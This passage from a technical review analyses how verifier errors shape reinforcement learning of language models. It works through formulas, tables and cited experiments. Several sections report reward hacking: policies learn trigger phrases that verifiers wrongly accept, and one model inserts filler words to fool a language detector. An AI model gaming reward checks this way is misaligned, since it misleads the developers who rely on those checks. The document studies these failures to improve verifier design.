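| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The policy's own mistakes did more harm at every rate, although the difference was under 2 points at the three middle rates. The gap was wider on three tests outside mathematics, where the scores at a 50% rate were 49.1 with the policy's own mistakes and 57.2 with the other errors.

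The middle column is a purer case of errors that nobody exploits, because the policy almost never earns reward from them. They still lowered accuracy by about 8 points between the 10% and 50% rates. Some of this loss comes from having fewer usable problems. With 4,000 problems and half the labels wrong, accuracy was 40.5% instead of 36.1%. Even at a 90% rate, about 80 usable problems were enough to raise accuracy well above its starting level. This makes it more plausible that the roughly 2,500 correct answer keys mixed in with the wrong ones in Shao and colleagues' dataset contributed to the surprisingly good results.

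One of Zhu and Kang's results doesn't fit this explanation. Training on their random integer keys left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, which is worse than training on the model's own mistakes. Unlike strings that the policy never writes, these keys occasionally match a rollout, and a single match in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87. Solving the problem rarely earned a reward, so training may have favored guessing a small integer over careful work, but Zhu and Kang did not test this. Using the model's favored mistake as the label is therefore worse than using a label the policy cannot match, but not necessarily worse than using any random label.

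Wrong labels don't determine everything the policy learns about their prompts, because all prompts share the same parameters. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on problems with wrong labels at first rose alongside accuracy on the others, and fell behind only later. They model this by comparing two forces. Prompts with right labels help the rest with a strength of γ(1 − ρ)G₁, and wrong labels pull the other way with a strength of ρG₂. Here ρ is the share of wrong labels, γ measures how much an update on one prompt helps another, and G₁ and G₂ are the typical sizes of the advantages on prompts with right and wrong labels. The helpful force is larger as long as

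ρ < γG₁ ÷ (γG₁ + G₂)

If G₁ and G₂ are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third.

Their remedy uses this early progress by replacing a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer has been growing more frequent and has also been the most common over the course of training. With half the labels wrong, this raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% when the wrong labels were answers the policy was unlikely to produce, and from 35.5% to 41.9% when they were the policy's own mistakes. Unlike a correction based on average error rates, the remedy can change the label on a particular prompt. But the supporting theorem assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong label, which may not be true of a model's habitual mistakes.

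### More rollouts against random flips

Experiments with random flips provide evidence that doesn't depend on whether the policy is exploiting anything. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. They set the FPR and FNR separately to values from 0% to 50% and used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 108 runs per model. Each run made one pass through the data with one random seed. More rollouts raised accuracy at all noise levels, but a gap remained between good and bad verifiers.

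For the larger model, they summarized final accuracy, as a fraction, with the equation

accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.565 FPR + 0.577 FNR − 0.936 FPR² − 1.052 FNR² − 1.978 FPR × FNR + 0.034 log₂(rollouts)

Doubling the number of rollouts adds about 3.4 points. The table compares the predicted results for a noisy verifier and a perfect one with the same number of rollouts, using this equation and the one for the smaller model.

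| FPR, FNR | Change for 1.5B model, points | Change for 0.5B model, points |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 0% | +5 | −14 |
| 0%, 50% | +3 | −10 |
| 40%, 40% | −18 | −30 |
| 50%, 50% | −42 | −47 |

Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, partly because the larger model's predicted accuracy is highest at an FPR of about 30% and an FNR of zero. Their equations give little support for this conclusion. For the larger model, the two error rates have almost the same coefficients, so the prediction depends mainly on their sum, which is 1 − J. An FNR of about 27% with no false positives also raises that model's predicted accuracy, by nearly 8 points. For the smaller model, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The predicted benefits of noise may come from the shape of the fitted curve or from chance. Because they ran only one seed per setting,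 Mitsuhashi and colleagues advise caution about which error rates are best.

The equation also can't show whether extra rollouts narrow the gap between two verifiers, because it adds the effect of rollouts to the effect of noise, which makes the predicted gap the same at any number of rollouts. An additional experiment used equal FPR and FNR and between 4 and 64 rollouts. The larger model did better with 30% error rates and 64 rollouts than with a perfect verifier and 4 rollouts, and the smaller one did so even at 40%. Sixteen times as many rollouts can therefore make up for a lot of noise, though a developer with a perfect verifier could use the extra rollouts too.

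Rad and colleagues' prediction is mostly about the number of training steps. In their equation, which assumes large groups, more rollouts make each update less erratic but don't move the policy further along its path. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass through GSM8K in batches of 32, only about 230 steps, because the training reward had levelled off in preliminary runs. But they also found that policies with high error rates took considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy, so some of the remaining gap could be due to unfinished learning.

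### How a penalty for drifting makes the gap permanent

These runs also included the penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts the lasting gap that El Mansouri and colleagues proved for such training, and it gives the point where the policy settles. Let p again be the probability of a wrong answer, and p_ref its value in the starting model. The penalty adds a term that pulls p back toward p_ref:

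−β × p(1 − p) × [log-odds(p) − log-odds(p_ref)]

Here β is the strength of the penalty and log-odds(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). The policy stops changing at the value p* where this pull equals the push from the rewards:

β × [log-odds(p_ref) − log-odds(p*)] = η × (J/σ(p*)) × p*(1 − p*) × (sum of y² + sum of z²)

A smaller J shrinks the right side, so the two sides are equal at a point closer to the starting model. If J is zero, p* equals p_ref, so the policy ends where it started.

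Take a prompt that the policy initially solves 20% of the time, with one right mode and one wrong mode, so that the last factor is 2. With an FPR of 10%, an FNR of 20% and β equal to a tenth of η, both sides divided by η come to 0.335 when p* is 0.123. Accuracy therefore settles at 87.7%, however long training continues. Solving the equation for other cases gives these final accuracies:

| FPR, FNR | J | β/η = 0.1 | β/η = 0.01 |
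|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | 1.0 | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 87.7% | 98.4% |
| 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 72.9% | 96.1% |
| 50%, 50% | 0.0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

A persistent gap in a run with a KL penalty is therefore consistent with Rad and colleagues' theory. By Gupta and Joshi's count, El Mansouri and colleagues' models lost 0.2 to 30.7 points to injected noise, and the penalty may account for part of that loss. The penalty probably explains less of the gap on GSM8K. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.01, which does not translate exactly into β/η, but if the two are similar, the table suggests a loss of only a few points unless J is close to zero.

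This reply doesn't apply to Zhu and Kang's mathematics runs, which had no KL penalty. The theory can explain their losses only with the negative J on prompts with wrong answer keys and some account of how learning false answers on those prompts affects performance on other problems.

### When random rewards raise scores

All of these comparisons assume that a higher score means the policy has learned from the verifier. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, reports an exception. Assigning rewards at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no improvement here, because J is zero when rewards are random. Correct answers mixed in with the wrong answer keys can't explain the gain either, because random rewards don't use an answer key.

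Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to ratio clipping, which stops an update from raising a token's probability further once it is a set proportion, often 20%, above its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches this limit at 0.12. At a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push each token up and down equally on average, but clipping blocks more of the increases for rare tokens. This can strengthen habits the model already favors, and accuracy rises if those habits tend to produce right answers.

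*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping bias does not explain the gains, according to Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. On that view, an accurate model produces fewer wrong responses that random rewards could reinforce by chance, so it suffers less damage and is more likely to improve.

A third explanation is that the model had seen the test questions before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point out that gains from random or wrong rewards appear mostly in Qwen2.5 models on established benchmarks such as MATH-500, and seldom in models like Llama. Gupta and Joshi cite a memorization test in which a model has to complete a MATH-500 question from its beginning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part 54.6% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B 3.8%. If training makes memorized answers easier to retrieve, scores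 can rise without better reasoning.

Inaccurate starting scores may be part of the problem too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations of the same models and found discrepancies. If the untrained model's score is too low, for example because of its answer format, the gain from training looks larger than it is.

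Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two published checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from soon after its developers switched to more selective, task-focused data. They trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 runs per condition. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With responses from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively.

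The responses and rewards were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the models themselves. This counts against explaining the gains only by how many wrong responses earn reward. The largest gain, from 13.5% to 80.0%, came from the best of 16 runs, but the average gain in that condition was 4.5 points. Random rewards can push different runs in different directions, so the averages are a better guide to what to expect.

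Pre-training also seems to explain why model families respond differently to noisy rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that further pre-training on mathematical data made Llama behave more like Qwen during reinforcement learning. This may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment at a flip rate that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated.

If random rewards can raise a Qwen2.5-Math score on MATH-500 by more than 20 points, smaller differences in that setting are weak evidence about verifier errors. This applies to Lv and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-7B lost only 4 points with 40% of questions flipped, and to the 9-point loss Zhu and Kang found on the same benchmark. The GSM8K results of Mitsuhashi and colleagues also come from Qwen2.5 models on an old benchmark. Zhu and Kang did include AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after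 their model's last update. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a 10-point loss on two years of problems is a difference of six problems. Zhu and Kang's database experiment is more persuasive, because the errors were natural and the losses appeared in five models from four families.

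## Whether accepting a wrong answer costs more than rejecting a right one

Youden's J weights the false positive and false negative rates equally. Developers often have to trade one for the other, because a stricter checker that accepts fewer wrong answers also rejects more right ones. Whether the trade helps training depends on how often the policy is already right and whether it can learn to trigger or avoid the checker's errors.

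### Random errors and the pass rate

In GRPO, the signal that favors right answers over wrong ones is the gap between their average advantages, which Rad and colleagues give as J/σ. An FPR of 20% and an FNR of 20% reduce J equally, but they have different effects on σ, the standard deviation of the verifier rewards. If s is the pass rate, meaning the share of rollouts that are right, then

σ² = J² × s(1 − s) + s × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − s) × FPR(1 − FPR)

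The first term comes from real differences in correctness, and the other two come from errors. Only right rollouts can be false negatives and only wrong ones can be false positives, so each error term scales with the share of rollouts it can affect. Suppose one verifier makes only false positives, at a rate e, and another makes only false negatives, at the same rate. The first verifier's variance exceeds the second's by e(1 − e)(1 − 2s). For any e, this difference is positive when the pass rate s is below 50%, so false positives weaken the signal more. Above 50%, false negatives weaken it more.

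When the pass rate is very high or very low, a small rate of one error can outweigh a large rate of the other. The table shows the advantage gap from Rad and colleagues' formula, which assumes large groups, and the exact average gap for groups of eight rollouts.

| Pass rate | Verifier error | Gap, large groups | Gap, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 10.05 | 2.61 |
| 1% | FPR 2% | 5.76 | 2.49 |
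| 1% | FNR 50% | 7.09 | 1.31 |
| 99% | None | 10.05 | 2.61 |
| 99% | FPR 2% | 9.95 | 2.56 |
| 99% | FNR 50% | 1.00 | 0.93 |

In large groups with a 1% pass rate, accepting 2% of wrong answers does more harm than rejecting half of the right ones. Of 10,000 rollouts, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong, so a 2% false positive rate lets through 198 wrong answers, which make up about two thirds of the accepted rollouts. The false negative rate would have to reach 67% to shrink the gap in normalized advantage between right and wrong answers as much. At a 99% pass rate, false negatives cause nearly all the harm because there are few wrong answers to accept.

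In groups of eight at a 1% pass rate, the ranking reverses, and rejecting a right answer does more harm than accepting a wrong one. The largest possible advantage in such a group is √7, or about 2.65, which a rollout gets when it is the only one the verifier accepts. A single right answer would have an advantage of about 10 in a very large group, so false positives have less to dilute here. False negatives matter more because only 7.7% of groups contain a right rollout, and an FNR of 50% leaves only 3.9% with one that the verifier accepts. False positives still add variance through updates toward wrong answers, but under random error these updates largely cancel.

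When the two error rates are equal, false positives are still worse than false negatives at pass rates below 50%, though by a smaller margin. At a 1% pass rate and a 50% error rate, the gap in groups of eight is 0.93 with false positives and 1.31 with false negatives. In large groups, it is 1.00 with false positives and 7.09 with false negatives.

### What the experiments with random errors found

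Rad and colleagues compared the two errors at the same J, 0.3, in their Python experiment. The policy reached a pass rate of 15.98% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.64% when all were false positives. It started at 12.8%, far below the crossover, so the direction of the difference fits the formula. For the groups of eight in these runs, the calculated gap at the starting pass rate is 0.75 with false negatives and 0.60 with false positives. But the measured difference of 1.3 points is only about eight of the 594 test problems.

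Rad and colleagues conclude from this result that false positives are especially dangerous. They also say that it supports their analysis of late training, in which the share of wrong answers shrinks as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them. But those rates favor the verifier that makes only false positives. The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of training. The formula is symmetric around a 50% pass rate, so two policies that start at 12.8% should have equal pass rates again at 87.2%, and the one trained with false positives should move ahead only after that. The Python runs ended long before that point.

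The random-error runs by Egashira and colleagues on decimal sums went much further. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were right.

| Model | Before training | No errors | FPR 20% | FNR 20% | FPR 50% | FNR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.6 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| OLMo3-7B | 16.2 | 93.5 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 80.0 |

OLMo lost more to false negatives, and Qwen lost more to false positives. By the same symmetry, the two errors should do equal harm at a pass rate of 83.8% for OLMo and 79.4% for Qwen. OLMo's results fit this, because it exceeded that rate with false positives but not with false negatives. Qwen's results do not fit, because both policies trained with 50% errors exceeded the rate, and the one trained with false negatives still did better. The mismatch may arise because the pass rate is an average over sums with three to six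 terms. A policy may solve some sums almost always and others rarely, and the two errors have opposite effects on those two groups.

Plesner and colleagues tested a grid of 25 combinations of FPR and FNR, each from 5% to 50%, but their design can't separate the effects of the two errors. For each group of rollouts, the program randomly decided whether to turn every pass into a failure and, independently, whether to turn every failure into a pass. If it did only one of these, all the test results in the group became identical and carried no information about correctness. If it did both, every result was reversed. Swapping the FPR and the FNR leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged, so training with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 50% should work as well as training with an FPR of 50% and an FNR of 5%.

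The ten mirrored pairs in the grid nevertheless differ by up to 2.6 points, which roughly indicates how far single runs can differ by chance. All the differences between the two errors in Rad and colleagues' and Egashira and colleagues' results are smaller than that, except OLMo's gap of 7.4 points at the 50% rate. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Rad and colleagues averaged five runs. Still, the experiments don't support a general ranking of the two errors when both are random.

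### A policy leaves one kind of error and seeks the other

Systematic errors break the symmetry. Suppose a trigger appears in a share x of responses, equally often in right and wrong ones. One verifier wrongly rejects right answers that contain the trigger, and another wrongly accepts wrong answers that contain it. The expected verifier rewards are

with false negatives: s × (1 − x)

with false positives: s + (1 − s) × x

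At the start, J is 1 − x for both verifiers, and a small rise in the pass rate increases the verifier reward by 1 − x times as much. But the first policy gets more reward by using the trigger less, which moves J toward 1, where right answers receive the full reward. Using the trigger more increases the second policy's reward and moves J toward zero, where right answers receive no more reward than wrong ones.

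The incentives also differ in strength, because a small change in x changes the reward by s times that amount under false negatives and by 1 − s times that amount under false positives. At a pass rate of 20%, the incentive to adopt the trigger for false positives is four times as strong as the incentive to drop the trigger for false negatives. A policy that rarely succeeds therefore learns to exploit false positives faster than it learns to avoid false negatives.

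Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case of escape with a verifier that rejected every right answer that a language-detection program classified as English. The FNR began close to 100%, because both models normally answered these sums in English. It then fell quickly, and accuracy rose after a longer delay than when the verifier rejected a particular format. GRPO needs very few non-English answers to start moving a model away from English. If four rollouts are all right and only one is in Chinese, the Chinese one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each English one gets −0.58.

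The two models avoided the false negatives in different ways. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but inserted repetitive words, which made the detection program misclassify the text. Both policies recovered the reward for right answers, but neither would suit a developer who wanted readable English explanations. A systematic false negative therefore acts as a hidden requirement on how the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi cite a milder example, in which policies learned to put their answers in a box to satisfy a widely used mathematics checker.

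Models don't always fully escape false rejections within a fixed training budget. When the verifier rejected answers without a displayed formula, OLMo finished 8.9 points below its result with an exact checker, although Qwen lost only half a point. OLMo lost much more from false acceptances, at least 39 points with each of the two numerical tolerances and each of the two keywords.

Real verifiers can make both kinds of error, so Egashira and colleagues also combined them. Adding the format-based false negatives to the false positives changed little, and training still stalled or collapsed. Combining the rule against English with the rule that accepts "Certainly", and letting the rejection take priority, had a larger effect. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped producing the English keyword, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely. It got around the language rule without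 giving up English words, which may be why it could still produce the keyword, but the experiment did not test this.

### When there is nothing to escape to

A policy can avoid a false negative only if the verifier rewards some other right answer. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every response in a domain, performance there can at best plateau. All the rewards are then equal, as they are when a verifier accepts every response, so in these cases it makes no difference whether the verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers.

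Ordinary false negatives fall between this case and the easily avoided format errors. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four responses from a reasoning model for each problem in Big-Math, the large collection of mathematics problems. They kept the 226,000 that followed the required format but that a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected. Two language models then reviewed each one. Both approved 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, which Xu and colleagues counted as false negatives. A manual check of 200 of these found only one that the models had wrongly approved.

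The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, not the FNR. The researchers sampled about a million responses, so if most of the others were right and the checker accepted them, the FNR was closer to 10%. The most common cause of wrongful rejections was natural language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

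Xu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 hard problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight rollouts on 50% of the prompts. According to the language models' verdicts, only 35% of prompts had no right rollout, so Prime Verifier's mistakes removed every reward on another 15%. The calculation for groups of eight predicts this kind of loss on hard problems, but the large-group formula leaves it out.

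The false negatives also persisted, affecting about 20% of rollouts on average throughout training. By the end, roughly half of the prompts had produced at least one. The policies did not learn to avoid these errors as they had the planted ones, perhaps because no single habit would have avoided them all. Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into 31 subcategories, many of which depend on how a particular problem's answer key is written.

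Xu and colleagues' remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks an answer only after Prime Verifier has rejected it. It adds about 6% overhead to training. The table shows accuracy after training with and without TinyV. HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 problems they chose because the answers are hard to check.

| Model and verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
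|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

The average gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points come largely from HardVerify-Math. Across the other three tests, the first model gains an average of 0.2 points and the second 1.6. Those tests may understate the benefit, because Xu and colleagues graded them with Prime Verifier, which rejects right answers in unfamiliar forms. They graded HardVerify-Math with a language model. However, they trained the models on problems selected because false negatives had occurred on them, which may have inflated the benefit. Natural false negatives therefore do seem to harm training, but mostly on problems whose answers can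 take many forms.

Xu and colleagues also prove that false negatives make the policy move less at each step, assuming, among other things, that success rises steadily with true rewards. This supports the claim that false negatives slow learning, but it doesn't show that they lower final accuracy, because smaller steps may still go in the right direction.

### Precision or J

Gupta and Joshi list as an open disagreement whether to put precision (the share of accepted responses that are right) first or to maximize J. They attribute the first position to Plesner and colleagues and the second to Rad and colleagues. But Plesner and colleagues state in the revised version of their paper that their experiments establish no general preference between precision and recall (the share of right responses that the verifier accepts). Training with their less precise judge gave much worse results, but the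 two judges graded the outputs of different policies and may have differed in other ways.

Precision is also an awkward target because it depends on the policy as well as the verifier. A verifier whose FPR and FNR are both 10% has a precision of 69% when the policy is right 20% of the time and 8% when it is right 1% of the time. Comparing the FPRs of two verifiers on the same set of responses avoids this problem.

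A strict verifier that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones has a J of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for this balanced verifier. If errors are random and groups are large, the formula gives a larger advantage gap for the strict verifier at pass rates below 14% and for the balanced one above that. In groups of eight, the balanced verifier gives the larger gap at every pass rate, because σ matters less in small groups. With eight rollouts, σ can change the gap by a factor of at most 1.43, so a verifier whose J is more than 1.43 times that of another always gives the larger gap. Maximizing J is therefore a good rule when errors are random and groups are of ordinary size.

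The strict verifier becomes the better choice if the balanced verifier's false positives have a trigger that the policy can learn. The balanced verifier's FPR can then rise from 10% to nearly 100%, while the strict verifier's FNR will probably stay the same or fall. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which describes a method for testing verifiers before training, focuses on false positives for this reason, calling them "more directly connected to reward hacking". The method assumes that the policy can't read the verifier's code and discovers errors only by sampling responses and receiving rewards, as in ordinary training. Arunkumar and colleagues found a higher damage ratio for optimistic verifiers, but this is weaker support for focusing on false positives because those verifiers' errors were also more learnable.

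A low false positive rate does not guarantee good training results. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the one-sided tolerance accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one but led to worse results. Strictness also fails if it removes the reward from almost every group, as can happen when the verifier rejects answers across a whole domain or when the policy seldom solves the problems. A strict verifier is better when the policy could learn to trigger the lenient one's false positives and the strict one still accepts some form of right answer on most prompts.

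Gupta and Joshi apply similar reasoning to replacing a rule-based checker, which mostly errs by rejecting right answers, with a judge, which mostly errs by accepting wrong ones. This exchanges a mild error for a dangerous one only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives. The same condition applies to TinyV, which can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. The exchange helped in Xu and colleagues' runs, but Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported.

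## How a rare false positive comes to dominate training

A published false positive rate for TinyV would describe only the responses on which its developers measured it. An unchanged verifier that wrongly accepts one response in a thousand at the start of training can end up accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gives.

### A worked example

Suppose on some prompt, the policy gives a right answer 1% of the time, an exploit (a wrong response that contains a trigger) 0.1% of the time, and an ordinary wrong answer the remaining 98.9%. The verifier accepts every right answer and every exploit, and rejects every ordinary wrong answer. Its FPR is about 0.1% and its J is 0.999, so the verifier would look almost perfect in an audit of the starting policy.

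A simple model of training multiplies each kind's share by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

new share = old share × e^(η × reward) ÷ (sum of these products over all kinds)

Rad and colleagues derive a rule of this form as the best possible step when the policy pays a KL penalty for moving away from its current position. If η is 0.693, then e^η is 2, and accepted responses double relative to rejected ones at every step:

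| Step | Right | Exploit | Ordinary wrong | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23.9% | 2.4% | 73.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 50.9% |
| 15 | 90.7% | 9.1% | 0.3% | 97.1% |
| 20 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.01% | 99.9% |

The FPR rises because ordinary wrong answers disappear while exploits remain. At the start there is one exploit for every 989 ordinary wrong answers. The ratio of exploits to ordinary wrong answers doubles at each step, so the two are equally common after about ten steps. If exploits had started ten times rarer, the initial FPR would have been much lower, but reaching this point would have taken only 3.3 more steps.

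Most responses can still be right when the FPR is near 100%. The update doubles right answers and exploits alike, so the ratio stays at ten right answers per exploit. Once ordinary wrong answers are gone, every response earns the same reward and accuracy stays at 90.9%.

If the verifier instead has no trigger but accepts any wrong answer at random 10% of the time, its initial FPR is about a hundred times as high. Right answers get an average reward of 1 and wrong ones 0.1, so the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of 2^0.9, or 1.87, at each step. Accuracy is 83.8% at step 10, almost the same as in the first run, but it reaches 99.96% at step 20. The FPR is still 10%, but hardly any wrong answers remain.

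On a harder prompt, right answers may be rarer than the exploit. If the policy starts with 0.01% right answers and 0.1% exploits and is trained with the first verifier again, 9.1% of its responses are right and 90.8% are exploits after 20 steps. The FPR follows nearly the same path as on the easier prompt, reaching 3.1% at step 5, 50.6% at step 10 and 99.9% at step 20. The verifier reward also approaches 1 on both prompts, so a reader can't tell from either the FPR or the reward that accuracy is ten times lower on the harder prompt.

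Under this update, final accuracy equals the verifier's precision on the starting policy's responses, which is 90.9% on the easier prompt and 9.1% on the harder one. This holds only if the verifier always gives the same response the same verdict. The verifier with random errors starts with a precision of 9.2%, but training with it removes almost all the wrong answers because it doesn't consistently accept any of them.

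### When the more common response wins

GRPO does not keep the ratio of right answers to exploits fixed, because the more common of two equally rewarded modes tends to displace the other. Rad and colleagues derive this for competing right modes, and extending it to exploits is an inference. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet worked out the corresponding theory for exploitable errors. The extension is plausible because right answers and accepted exploits in the same group share the same advantage. If A is that advantage, then

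change in log(right share ÷ exploit share) = η × A × (right share − exploit share)

On the easier prompt, right answers start out more common, and the ratio moves further in their favor. If each of the three kinds is a single mode, the exploit's share peaks at about 0.6% and then falls toward zero. On the harder prompt, the right answer's share rises from 0.01% to about 0.2%, then falls toward zero as the exploit takes over. The multiplicative update can't produce this fall because right answers always earn the highest reward available, so they never lose share.

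Whether the exploit comes to dominate depends more on the sizes of individual modes than on the total number of right answers. Suppose the right answers, which make up 1% of all answers on the easier prompt, are split evenly among 20 methods, at 0.05% each. The exploit, at 0.1%, is then the most common accepted mode, and its logit rises twice as fast as that of any right method. It would eventually dominate even though right answers outnumber it ten to one at the start.

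Experimental support for this account is mixed. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase "let me verify". The phrase appeared in 5.9% of the model's initial responses, which were correct less often than average. The policy learned to answer correctly without the phrase and reached a true reward of 0.89, about the same as with an exact verifier. The multiplicative update would have kept the ratio of exploits to right answers constant. Under the GRPO rule, the exploit should fade if right answers are more common than exploits, as they probably were here.

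But Egashira and colleagues report that a policy can collapse completely even when the initial FPR is very low. In these runs, right answers should have outnumbered exploits on average. One possible explanation is that exploits were more common than right answers on the longest sums, and the policy then began using them on shorter sums too. A trigger that works on every prompt can spread like this because it is rewarded wherever the policy tries it, whereas the right answer to one sum earns no reward on another.

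Other experiments used triggers that worked only some of the time. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" 50% of the time, the policy did not learn the exploit, and training was only slightly delayed. At 80%, Qwen's true reward at first fell as in a collapse, then began to recover after about step 100. The multiplicative update gives a similar rise and fall in exploits. If exploits on the harder prompt pass 80% of the time, they grow to about half of all responses by step 15, because they gain on ordinary wrong answers faster than right answers gain on them. Right answers, which always pass, then overtake exploits, which fall to 14% by step 30.

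### Picking the best of n responses

A rare false positive can also become common without any training. Suppose a developer samples n responses, runs the verifier on each, and submits one of the accepted responses at random. If the verifier accepts a share s of responses, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^n. The chosen response is wrong with a probability of 1 minus the precision, whatever n is. Multiplying the two gives

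chance of submitting a false positive = (1 − precision) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the matching formula for right answers, in which the first factor is the precision. For the two prompts above, the formulas give:

| n | Easier prompt, right | Easier prompt, false positive | Harder prompt, right | Harder prompt, false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
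| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 60.8% | 6.1% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 60.7% |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

In the remaining cases, the verifier accepts nothing and the developer submits nothing. With ten samples on the easier prompt, this verifier yields a right answer 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for a perfect verifier. With 1,000 samples, it yields one 90.9% of the time, compared with almost 100%. Iyengar proves that the loss from false positives is at most the number of samples times the average false positive rate, so a test with few samples can make a flawed verifier look perfect.

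As n grows, the shares approach the same limits as under the multiplicative update, except when errors are random. Each sampled response gets only one verdict, so chance acceptances don't average out as they do over many training steps. With a random FPR of 10% on the easier prompt, the share of right answers approaches 9.2%, whereas training reached 99.96%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling in programming. It used the original unit tests from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks as the verifier, and much larger test suites to determine which programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program converted decimals to integers but still passed, because the original tests contained only integers.

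Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some of these models, even the programs that passed were right less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples could match GPT-4o's accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when a right program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. It was five or fewer for all four models they plotted.

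They found that false positives became more frequent with more attempts, although each attempt is independent of the last. This happens because easy tasks tend to produce an accepted program early, which leaves the tasks where false positives are more likely. When the two prompts in the table are combined, the same effect raises the share of submitted answers that are wrong from 17% at n = 1 to 42% at n = 1,000, even though the share stays constant on each prompt.

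Iyengar reports that the FPR rises with the generating model's ability on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, a set of competition problems. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, which concerns precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and has an FPR of 5%, one in six of its accepted programs is wrong. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and has an FPR of 20%, about one in 21 is wrong. An FPR measured on a weak policy may therefore be too low for the stronger policy that training produces, even without an exploit.

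### Why a small test can't predict a large one

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. The ROC curve plots the share of correct responses accepted against the FPR as the threshold changes. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this curve and the model's initial accuracy on a prompt fully determine the accuracy of best-of-n, which submits the highest-scoring of n responses, and of rejection sampling, which draws responses until one passes the threshold.

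With unlimited samples, both methods approach the same accuracy:

odds of a right answer = slope of the ROC curve at zero FPR × starting odds

The slope compares how often right and wrong responses get the highest scores. For a model that starts out right 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a slope of 10 limits accuracy to 71%, and a slope of 100 limits it to 96%. A verifier that scores some right responses above every wrong one allows an accuracy of 100%.

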